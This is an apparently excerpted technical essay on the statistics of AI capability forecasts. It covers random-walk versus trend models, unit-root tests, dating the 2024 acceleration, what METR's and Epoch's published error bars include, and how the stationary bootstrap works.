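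Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied regression on time, the type of regression AI forecasters use most. Regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an R² of about 0.44, whatever the length of the series. The residuals show only about 14% as much variation as the original series, so the line seems to have captured most of the movement. They also show apparent cycles that are entirely a product of the detrending. Pairs of detrended random walks can correlate spuriously too, which is a reason for some caution about Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71 between detrended benchmark scores. However, chance correlations are as likely to be negative as positive and shouldn't produce such a high average over ten pairs.

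The upward trend in AI progress is not in doubt, so the main problem is the error bar on its slope. If the worked series is a random walk, a regression on time gives a standard error of about 0.022 doublings a quarter, but the fitted slope actually varies by 0.12 from one such series to another. The regression would put the doubling time at 3.8 to 4.2 months, a range more than five times too narrow. A longer series makes the mismatch worse, because the reported error shrinks faster than the real one. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Durlauf and Phillips, 1988) provided a mathematical theory of such effects, which earlier researchers had studied mostly by simulation.

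### Why unit-root tests have little power

In principle, deviations from the fitted line can show which model is right. Suppose each quarter's deviation is φ times the previous one plus a new shock. If φ is 0, shocks last one quarter. If φ is 0.8, they lose a fifth of their size each quarter. If φ is 1, they never fade and the series is a random walk, which statisticians describe as having a unit root. The usual test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, estimates φ and rejects a random walk if the estimate is far enough below 1.

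Fitting a trend removes much of the persistence that the test measures. Even a true random walk of 20 steps typically yields an estimate of φ of only about 0.5. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test therefore rejects a random walk only when the estimate is below about 0.28 with 25 observations, or below about 0.60 with 50.

Independent deviations usually meet that threshold, so a short series is often enough to rule out one of the two extremes. Slowly fading shocks are much harder to recognise. With a true φ of 0.8 and 25 observations, the test rejects a random walk only slightly more often than it would if the series were one. With 50 observations, it does so in roughly one case in five. The distinction matters for the forecast because a φ of 0.8 gives the worked series a three-year range of about a factor of 8 either way, far from both 2.4 and 20. Failing to reject a random walk usually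 shows only that the series is short. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their cost series, which often had 15 or 20 yearly values, much too short for such tests.

Splitting the same years into smaller steps adds little evidence about whether progress follows a fixed trend or a random walk. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated the power of these tests, which is the chance of rejecting a random walk when it is false. Over a wide range of cases, power depended more on the time the data covered than on the number of observations. Seeing whether a shock fades requires data from long enough after it, and turning five years of quarterly horizons into 260 weekly values doesn't extend the period covered. METR's whole record, which begins with a model from 2019, covers less than eight years.

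A break in the trend also makes it harder to tell a trend from a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with one break, the standard tests can't reject a random walk, however much data there is. Deviations from a single trend line then look like lasting shocks. In the earlier example of a series whose growth doubled halfway through, these deviations had an autocorrelation of 0.83, compared with the 0.5 to 0.6 typical of a random walk of that length.

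Perron then allowed for one break in each of a set of American economic series. The break was a drop in level at the 1929 crash for the long yearly series and a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock for postwar quarterly output. With these breaks, he rejected a random walk for most series, including 11 of the 14 in a collection that earlier economists had taken as evidence for random walks. In his account, ordinary fluctuations fade and only a few large events have permanent effects.

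The same could be true of AI progress, with reasoning training as one such event. A forecaster could then fit a line to the data since that event and get a narrow range, but the range would apply only if no similar event happened before the forecast date. If such events happen once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 35%, but one event in seven years is far too little data to estimate that frequency.

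### Dating the acceleration of 2024

METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of about 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, these rates give growth by a factor of about 48, 330 and 5,100. The three figures aren't independent, because all three windows include the models released from 2024 on. A range extending a factor of 20 either side of the middle figure covers the other two, but a factor of 2.4 covers neither. An analyst who trusted the fixed trend would therefore have to choose a window and be confident in the choice.

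The choice of period also changes the forecast dates of milestones. When Kwa and colleagues used the whole period, their central estimate for a one-month time horizon was mid-2029. The trend from 2024 and early 2025 would put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

Epoch AI dates an acceleration of the ECI to April 2024. Searching for a date makes a break easier to find, and a date that seems fixed in advance can have the same problem. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated 1929 and 1973 as known in advance. Economists knew these dates were promising because they had already seen what the series did afterwards. Similarly, the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 seems an obvious candidate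 for a break partly because the charts bend around that time.

An analyst who tests for a change in growth at a single date fixed in advance can call it significant at the 5% level when its t-statistic exceeds about 2. If the analyst instead tests every date in the middle 70% of a long series, some date will pass that threshold about a third of the time even if growth never changed. Bringing the false alarm rate back to 5% requires a t-statistic of almost 3.

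In the worked series, with iid increments, the difference in growth between the first ten quarters and the last ten has a standard error of 0.22 doublings a quarter. If the break date were fixed in advance, a fall in doubling time from 5.7 months to 3.1 would be just significant. If the date were found by searching the series, the fall would have to be from about 7.1 months to 2.8. Even if growth really had risen from 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a quarter, a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the break date of about 11 quarters on either side, which in total is longer than the series. The five-month gap between Epoch's date and the first reasoning models is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that those models caused the acceleration.

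These calculations treat the series as a random walk. If it followed a fixed trend with the same scatter in its increments, the standard error of the change would be about 0.05, and a far smaller acceleration would be significant even after a search. Whether the same data show a clear break can therefore depend on which model is assumed.

Kwa and colleagues, for example, regressed time horizons on release date and found that o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, which suggests that growth had sped up. But if time horizons followed a random walk like the worked series, the next point would typically fall about one and a half times as far from the fitted line as the regression assumes, and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.06. This is only a rough guide, because METR's real series is shorter and unevenly spaced, but it makes o3 look much less exceptional.

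### Several curves through METR's data

Either a straight line with a bend or a smooth upward curve can describe faster growth. A 2026 Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits four curves for AI ability over time to the runs behind METR's January 2026 estimates. It estimates each AI model's ability, each task's difficulty and the trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long humans need for it. A linear curve means a constant doubling time, and a quadratic curve means a doubling time that keeps shrinking. A power law allows growth to speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

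All four fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out observations differ by at most about 6 points, which the post treats as too little to choose between them, but their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average date at which the 50% time horizon reaches each of two lengths, with 95% intervals.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
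| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The power-law fit gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. Yet the saturating curve, which eventually stops growing, fits about as well as the others. The data so far may rule out a slowdown that has already begun, but they provide little evidence about a ceiling above current levels. Fitting a fifth curve, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, was even less informative because the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed before seeing any data.

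A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier models. A second round of fits with all the models brought the scores even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older models added a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits badly. The reanalysis didn't include a line with a break, so it can't show whether a sudden change in 2024 fits the data better than gradual acceleration.

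The post also claims that METR's horizons for an 80% success rate are about ten times too long. METR's researchers disputed this, and one of them had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Even a tenfold error would shift only the level of the horizons, not their growth rate. On the linear path, the post's correction delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, which is longer than the delay of about a year given in the post's summary.

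According to the post, its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human completion times as exact. They also depend on the assumption that ability follows a smooth curve that no shock shifts permanently. For the linear path, the interval for reaching a one-month horizon is 14 months wide. If ability instead followed a random walk with the scatter of the worked series, the uncertainty after three years would be 4.3 doublings either way, or about 17 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

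Results from new models will eventually distinguish between some of these curves. A one-month horizon reached between March and October 2028 would fall within the intervals of the linear, quadratic and power-law paths. Reaching it in 2027 would be evidence against the linear path, but weaker evidence against a random walk with the same average growth, because a run of favourable shocks could produce the same result.

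## What the published error bars of METR and Epoch measure

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2019, 166 to 240 days, covers errors in measuring the frontier models that the trend is based on. It would shrink to almost nothing if METR had unlimited tasks, even though there are only 12 of those models. It doesn't cover the uncertainty about whether progress follows a fixed trend or a random walk, which can matter much more in a forecast. Epoch AI's intervals for the ECI cover other errors, and some of those intervals aren't confidence intervals.

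### From task runs to a doubling time

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit estimates the 50% horizon h and the steepness β. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR groups similar tasks into families, and a task from a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task and not 16 times. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, then gives the doubling time. The line gives every model the same weight, however uncertain its horizon.

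The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by resampling the real one at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw from the model's recorded runs.

Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, recalculating the horizons and the line each time. The published interval is the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

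Each level treats its units as exchangeable, meaning that swapping two of them would not change the probabilities. This is reasonable for runs, because a model's third attempt at a task is no different in kind from its fifth. Attempts at the same task do tend to have the same result, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, whereas independent runs would have agreed for about 60%. The bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole tasks before runs, so eight identical results on a task don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

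Exchangeability is more doubtful for families. The bootstrap treats METR's families as a random sample from a larger population, but nobody drew them at random. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, according to a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure by one of the paper's main authors.

In January 2026, METR released a new task suite that kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some in altered form, and added 73. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old interval, 129 to 211 days, was meant to cover the change from an entirely new set of tasks, so an update that kept most of the old ones should have moved the estimate less. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution.

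### Resampling the models

The three levels of resampling keep the list of models fixed. As a separate check, Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models when they extrapolated the trend to a one-month horizon. Each model kept its release date and horizon, but it could appear more than once in a resample or not at all. With 12 models, about 35% of resamples leave out GPT-2, the only model from 2019.

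Drawing models one by one preserves the trend, because every horizon stays attached to its date, but it discards the order of the deviations from the trend. If three models in a row lie above the line, a resample may include only one of them, next to a later model that lies below the line. The method therefore treats the deviations in such a run as independent.

If the worked series is a random walk, resampling its levels this way gives a standard error for the slope that is more than five times too small, about the same as the one from the regression formula. Resampling blocks of neighbouring models would preserve some of the dependence, but 12 models make only a few blocks.

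### Errors that all models share

Because every model attempts much the same tasks, the errors in the models' estimated horizons are correlated. If the tasks happen to be easy for AIs, all the estimates will be too high.

Two models can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better. If each log horizon has a standard error of s and the two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between the log horizons is 2s²(1 − r). METR's intervals have typically extended a factor of 2 either way, so s is about 0.5 doublings. The 95% range for the ratio of the two horizons would then extend a factor of 2.7 either way if the errors were independent, but only 1.6 if their correlation were 0.8 (an illustrative value). METR computes the intervals separately for each model, so a reader can't recover the correlation from them.

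A shared error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, because it shifts the whole line on a log scale up or down without changing its slope. If the error depends on task length, it does change the slope, because newer models have longer horizons.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are annotators' estimates. When they timed people on a few of the tasks, the estimates were about right for tasks of one to four hours, but the easiest tasks took 33 minutes instead of the estimated 3.9. This underestimate made the horizons of weak models far too short, because those models solve mainly easy tasks. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew by a factor of 4.6 on METR's tasks and 43 on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench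 Verified was around 70 days, about half the 143 days measured on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

METR's own task lengths could have a milder version of this problem. People have completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The suite's task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range, or 13 doublings, so an error that builds up to a factor of 2 over the whole range changes the long-run growth rate by about 8%. Estimates of recent growth are more vulnerable. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If METR had the one-hour tasks right but overestimated the five-hour tasks by a factor of 2, only 1.4 of those doublings would be real. The January note on limitations credits Tom Cunningham of METR with the point that such an error could distort the acceleration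 of 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check couldn't cover one bias that varies with task length. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than it looks.

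### What a change of method does to a horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software contained an error that resampling could not reveal, because it affected every resample. The curve fit included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation) that was strong enough to make all the curves too shallow. The best models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so their curves fall to 50% only near or beyond its longest tasks. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon longer. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions.

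A 20% fall is a loss of 0.32 doublings. If it affects only the last level of the worked series, growth over the full five years, measured in doublings, falls by about 2%. Growth over the last year falls from 3 doublings to 2.68, and the doubling time for that year rises from 4 months to 4.5. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026, including the 131-day figure for the period since 2023, predate the correction.

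The March note then varies other choices, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours after the correction. The results are surprisingly sensitive to very easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen to 9 hours. The logistic curve puts success on such tasks near 100%, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower and extend it further into long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. One of them, a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models, best predicted results on held-out task families.

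Excluding the tasks METR has made public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the reduction comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, part of METR's suite, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate.

Noise in the human times also inflates long horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. In METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The note estimates the effect of this noise by adding more of it, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The same calculation on private tasks alone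 gives 5 hours and 20 minutes.

That last figure is right at the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 after the March correction, 5.3 to 66 hours. METR is somewhat reassured that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside its intervals, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate, so their effects wouldn't average out as random errors would. METR also estimates that noise in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the estimated rate of recent growth as well as the level.

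This matters more as models approach the limits of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the point of 50% success to locate it. When the January update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

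Sparse tasks affected the estimates at shorter lengths too. A December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, then estimated from the data how average difficulty depends on human time, requiring only that difficulty not fall as tasks get longer. The fitted curve is close to a straight line, except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

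To check the result, they predicted success on task families left out of the fit. Their versions scored better on average than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures. The horizons changed most for AIs that METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps the straight-line assumption, so its intervals don't account for error in that assumption.

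An uneven scale can make steady progress look like a change of pace. Suppose AI ability rises by 0.75 units a quarter, and each doubling of human time adds 1 unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.25. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings but less than 1 unit of ability, so the horizon crosses that range in four months instead of almost 16. A chart of the horizon would show growth jumping from 0.75 to 3 doublings a quarter and then dropping back.

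METR's published chart may contain less of this distortion than the example suggests. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their own horizon estimates matched METR's less closely. METR drew a straight line through the flat region, and so seems to have measured something closer to ability than to the horizon as defined. That helps anyone studying the pace of progress, but it makes the horizons of GPT-4 and similar models harder to take literally. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they did not use release dates in the fit.

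Nobody knows the shape of the scale beyond 30 hours. It could have another flat stretch, in which case horizons would appear to accelerate as models reached it.

### Epoch's intervals for the ECI

The ECI estimates difficulty from benchmark scores alone, without human completion times. In the original version by Ho and colleagues, the error bars show how far one model's capability can move from its best-fit value before the total fitting error rises by 5%.

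The 5% rise in squared error that Epoch uses to set its bars isn't based on a probability. If the errors are independent and equally large, then with 1,324 scores and about 250 fitted values, a 5% rise corresponds to roughly seven textbook standard errors, which would make the bars much wider than 95% intervals. The errors probably aren't independent, because models from one developer share strengths, so it is hard to say what probability the bars represent. Oddly, if Epoch doubled its dataset and the fit stayed equally good, the bar for a model with no new scores would widen by about 40%, because 5% of the total error would be twice as large.

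The estimated growth rate is 0.55 units a year, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The interval applies to the trend in models that set a record when released, and presumably reflects how those models scatter around the trend line. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is 11.5 times the lower. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone would produce a ratio of 11.4 over three years, so the interval makes almost no allowance for future shocks or for errors in the conversion to time horizons.

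Re-estimating the index can change old scores as well as add new ones, because all capabilities and difficulties are estimated together. Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Once better models are released, the estimated difficulty may fall, and the scores of earlier models tested on those benchmarks would tend to fall too.

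The unit can change too. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 1.1 and dividing every slope by 1.1 leaves all predictions the same, so the data can't determine the scale. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. If new data change how steep WinoGrande is relative to the other benchmarks, every gap between models grows or shrinks, and so does the growth rate. Ratios are safer to compare between editions because rescaling doesn't affect them. For example, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so growth of 0.55 units a year is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 each year.

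### What each interval includes

Kwa and colleagues varied more factors for the one-month forecast than for the doubling time, including the models, the weighting of tasks and the human times. Their 80% interval is about two years wide. They say the plot "does not account for future changes in the trend", or for the possibility that real work differs from the tasks. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omissions.

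METR's November 2026 update made the second omission easier to see. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Resampling automatically scored coding tasks can't reveal that kind of weakness.

| Published interval | Sources of error included | Sources of error left out |
|---|---|---|
| METR, horizon of one model (Opus 4.6: 5.3 to 66 hours) | Choice of families and tasks, luck in the runs | Shape of the success curve, noise in human times, work unlike the tasks |
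| METR, doubling time since 2019 (166 to 240 days) | Choice of families and tasks, luck in the runs | Choice of models, dependence between successive models, length-dependent errors in human times, changes of trend |
| METR, date of a one-month horizon (80% interval, about two years wide) | Tasks, runs, models drawn one by one, weighting and regularisation, random noise in human times | Dependence between successive models, future changes of trend, work unlike the tasks |
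| Epoch, capability of one model (5% rise in fitting error) | How sharply the fit worsens when the score moves | Any stated probability, choice of benchmarks, errors shared by related models |
| Epoch, growth rate (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) | Probably the scatter of record-setting models around the line | Choice of benchmarks, changes of scale, dependence between successive models, changes of trend |
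| Epoch, time horizon in October 2028 (2.6 to 30 weeks) | Apparently only the growth rate | Future shocks, errors in converting capability to time, changes of trend |

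## How the stationary bootstrap works

Most of the published intervals don't account for dependence between successive models. Saks's remedy is the stationary bootstrap, which resamples a series in blocks so that neighbouring values mostly stay together. The method works only on series without trends or breaks, so analysts have to transform AI progress data before applying it. The choice of transformation can affect the error bar more than the resampling does.

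### What shuffling single points destroys

Bradley Efron's original bootstrap of 1979 treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. Suppose a series has six quarterly increments, measured in doublings: 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. An analyst draws six of these values at random, with replacement, and might get 0.4, 1.2, 0.3, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.5. The analyst averages them and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The standard deviation of those averages, here 0.147, estimates the standard error of the mean.

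The original series has three fast quarters followed by three slow ones, and in four of its five neighbouring pairs both values lie on the same side of the average. In the resampled series, only half the pairs do on average, because each draw is independent of the one before. The method would also give 0.147 if fast and slow quarters had alternated, even though that pattern would be evidence of a very different kind of dependence.

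Politis (2003), in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*, explains that the ordinary bootstrap estimates the variance of single observations but misses all the covariances between them. With a rho of 0.45, its standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.62, however long the series is.

### The algorithm step by step

The method of Politis and Romano (1994), in *The stationary bootstrap*, needs one setting, a probability p. For a series of N observations, the steps are:

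1. Pick one of the N observations at random as the start of the new series.
2. With probability 1 − p, add the observation that follows it in the original series. With probability p, jump to a new random observation and add that one.
3. If the next observation would lie beyond the end of the series, continue from the first one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new series has N values.
5. Recompute the statistic, such as the average increment.
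6. Do all of this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a range.

For the six increments, the procedure might start at the second value, continue twice, jump to the sixth, wrap around to the first and continue once more. The new series is 1.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.5, 1.1, 1.2, with an average of 0.90. It keeps most of the original neighbours but contains two artificial pairs, one at the jump and one where the end meets the beginning. (Six numbers can show the mechanics but are far too few for a useful standard error.)

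A block is a run of observations between two jumps. Every block has at least one observation, and with probability 1 − p it continues as if it were starting again. Its mean length L therefore satisfies L = 1 + (1 − p)L, so L = 1/p. With p = 1/3, blocks have three observations on average, but a third of them have only one.

The same probability, p, determines how much dependence survives resampling. Two values k steps apart in the new series belong to the same block with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and otherwise they are unrelated. The bootstrap therefore multiplies the autocorrelation at distance k by (1 − p)ᵏ. If the true autocorrelation is ρᵏ, the resampled series behaves as if ρ were (1 − p)ρ. With a ρ of 0.45 and an average block length of three, this reduces ρ to 0.30, so autocorrelation raises the standard error by a factor of 1.36 instead of the correct 1.62.

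### Fixed blocks and random blocks

Earlier methods used blocks of one fixed length b. In 1986, Edward Carlstein cut a series into separate blocks, computed the statistic on each, and estimated the statistic's variance from the spread of the results. In 1989, Hans Künsch proposed drawing blocks from the set of all overlapping blocks and joining the drawn blocks into a new series of the original length. A series of 20 increments has five separate blocks of length four, or 17 if the blocks can overlap.

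Overlapping blocks underrepresent the ends of the series. The first and last increments each appear in only one of the 17 blocks, while most others appear in four, so the resampled averages don't centre exactly on the sample average. Wrapping the data around a circle gives every observation the same weight. Politis and Romano had already done this with fixed blocks in their circular bootstrap of 1992.

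Fixed blocks also put the joins in predictable places. If b is four, the fourth and fifth values of the new series always come from different blocks, whereas the third and fourth always come from the same one. The dependence between neighbours then varies with their position, so the new series isn't stationary even if the original was. With random lengths, a join is equally likely at every position, so the new series is stationary.

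The joins matter most for statistics that describe dependence. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, shows that a plain block bootstrap of the lag-one correlation creates pairs of values that never occurred in the data. He recommends forming the pairs first and then resampling blocks of pairs. An analyst who computed rho from series resampled in blocks of average length three would get values about a third too low.

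### Conditions for a valid error bar

The method has three main requirements. The original series must be stationary. Dependence has to fade quickly enough that values far apart are nearly independent, and a rho below 1 with geometric decay meets this condition. Lastly, as the sample grows, blocks must get longer but take up a shrinking share of it. Blocks that stayed short would always cut off some of the dependence, and blocks as long as the series would leave nothing to vary between resamples. (The proofs also require a finite variance and somewhat more.)

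The method's name makes it easy to misuse. "Stationary" describes the resampled series, which is stationary even if the original data are not, so resampling removes any trend in the data.

Suppose an analyst resamples the 21 levels of the worked series, which rise by 15 doublings, in blocks averaging five levels. A resample may climb for five quarters and then drop from a level in the last year to one in the first. Each position in the new series is equally likely to hold any of the 21 levels, so the expected growth from the first position to the last is zero. The 95% range for growth would run from about −0.6 to 0.6 doublings a quarter, which excludes the observed rate of 0.75.

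### Choosing the block length

Short blocks cut off dependence and make the estimated variance too low, which is a bias. Long blocks leave few independent pieces, so the estimate varies a good deal from sample to sample. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, choose the mean length b that minimises the sum of the squared bias and the variance,

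G²/b² + Db/N.

G is the sum of the autocovariances at all distances, each multiplied by its distance, so it is large when dependence lasts long. D depends on the long-run variance g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = (2G²/D)^(1/3) · N^(1/3).

The best block length grows only with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data doubles it.

Their value of D for the stationary bootstrap was wrong because it relied on a variance calculation in which Daniel Nordman later found an error. Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, replaced an expression between 4g² and 7g² with 2g², which makes the correct blocks 26% to 52% longer than the original formula implies. When each method uses its best block length, the stationary bootstrap's mean squared error in large samples is 31% higher than that of a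 bootstrap with circular blocks of fixed length. The old calculation had put it at two to three times as high.

If autocorrelation decays geometrically, the corrected rule becomes b = (2ρ/(1 − ρ²))^(2/3) · N^(1/3). The table combines this rule with the earlier result that the bootstrap replaces ρ with (1 − p)ρ.

| Rho | Best mean block, 20 observations | Best mean block, 200 observations | Factor needed for the standard error | Factor supplied with 20 observations |
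|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 2.38 | 1.91 |

The bootstrap corrects too little even with the best block length. With a rho of 0.45, the range for growth in the worked series should be 0.39 to 1.11 doublings a quarter, but the bootstrap would give about 0.45 to 1.05. These figures assume that the sample autocorrelations match the true ones, which is optimistic for 20 observations.

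G and g are unknown, so the analyst estimates them from the sample autocorrelations. Politis and White find the last distance at which the autocorrelation is clearly different from zero, then use the autocorrelations up to twice that distance, giving less weight to those in the second half. *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (2014) reports that their rule achieves the best possible rate of convergence for variance estimation, but this result applies to large samples. In Patton and colleagues' simulations with 200 observations, the chosen length was close to the best one on average, but its standard deviation ranged from 34% to 94% of the best length, depending on rho.

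The result can depend on what counts as "clearly different from zero". Politis and White give the example of a simulated series of 500 observations with a rho of 0.3. Their default settings put the last relevant distance at 6, but slightly different settings put it at 12 or 1, and they recommend choosing 1 in such a case. Their default threshold is 2√(log₁₀N/N), or 0.51 for 20 observations. An estimated rho of 0.45 in the worked series would therefore count as zero, and someone applying the rule literally would find no dependence to preserve.

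### Removing a trend or taking differences

An analyst has to make a progress series stationary before applying the bootstrap. One option is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the series and resample the deviations from that line in blocks. The analyst then adds the resampled deviations back to the line, refits the slope and repeats the process. This method assumes that the series follows a fixed trend with a constant growth rate and that shocks fade over time.

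Alternatively, the analyst can resample the increments and add them up to make a new path of levels. Politis recommends this for series with a unit root. Because each new level starts from the previous one, the path has no sudden drops at the joins. This version makes shocks permanent, but it still assumes that the increments have a constant mean.

The bootstrap doesn't correct for preparing the data the wrong way. If the series in the worked example is a random walk and the analyst removes a fitted line, the regression's standard error for the slope is more than five times too small. Even if the bootstrap captured all the autocorrelation in the deviations from the line, the standard error would still be only a third of what it should be.

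The error bar can also be too wide if the series follows a fixed trend with independent deviations. The increments are then negatively autocorrelated, which the stationary bootstrap should preserve, but the joins between blocks weaken this correlation. With an average block length of three, the standard error is still nearly three times too large, compared with 4.5 times for the iid formula.

Neither preparation removes a break. For the version of the worked series whose growth doubles halfway through, the bootstrap would mix blocks from both halves. With an average block length of three, the 95% range for growth would be about 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a quarter. This range is a little wider than the iid range because the difference in growth between the halves looks like autocorrelation, but it is still centred on the overall average.

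### Variants for series that change

Politis says that block methods tolerate mild non-stationarity. If the behaviour of a series changes slowly, he suggests a local block bootstrap, which fills each part of the new series with blocks from nearby dates. Increments from 2025 could then replace others from 2025 or late 2024, but not those from 2019. This method suits gradual acceleration better than a sudden break, and restricting the dates leaves fewer blocks to draw from.

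Efstathios Paparoditis and Politis developed a residual-based block bootstrap in 2003 for testing whether a series is a random walk. The analyst regresses each level on the previous one and keeps the residuals, then uses blocks of them as the steps of artificial random walks. Computing the test statistic on each walk shows what values to expect if the series is a random walk. This procedure estimates the persistence of the series before resampling, whereas simple differencing imposes a unit root from the outset, which can waste information if the series doesn't have one.

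Classical unit-root tests can have false alarm rates far from the stated level, as Hansen and Racine note in *Bootstrap Model Averaging Unit Root Inference*, so these tests are a common use for the bootstrap. A bootstrap can bring the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but it can't supply the long record needed to see whether shocks fade.

*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) uses random multipliers instead of blocks. The method estimates the current level with a moving average that gives older observations less weight, and updates it as each new value arrives. To calculate the error bar, it subtracts the previous moving average from each observation, because the overall average may be far from the current level. It then multiplies each difference by a random number. These random numbers are autocorrelated, so neighbouring differences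 tend to change together, which preserves the dependence in the data.

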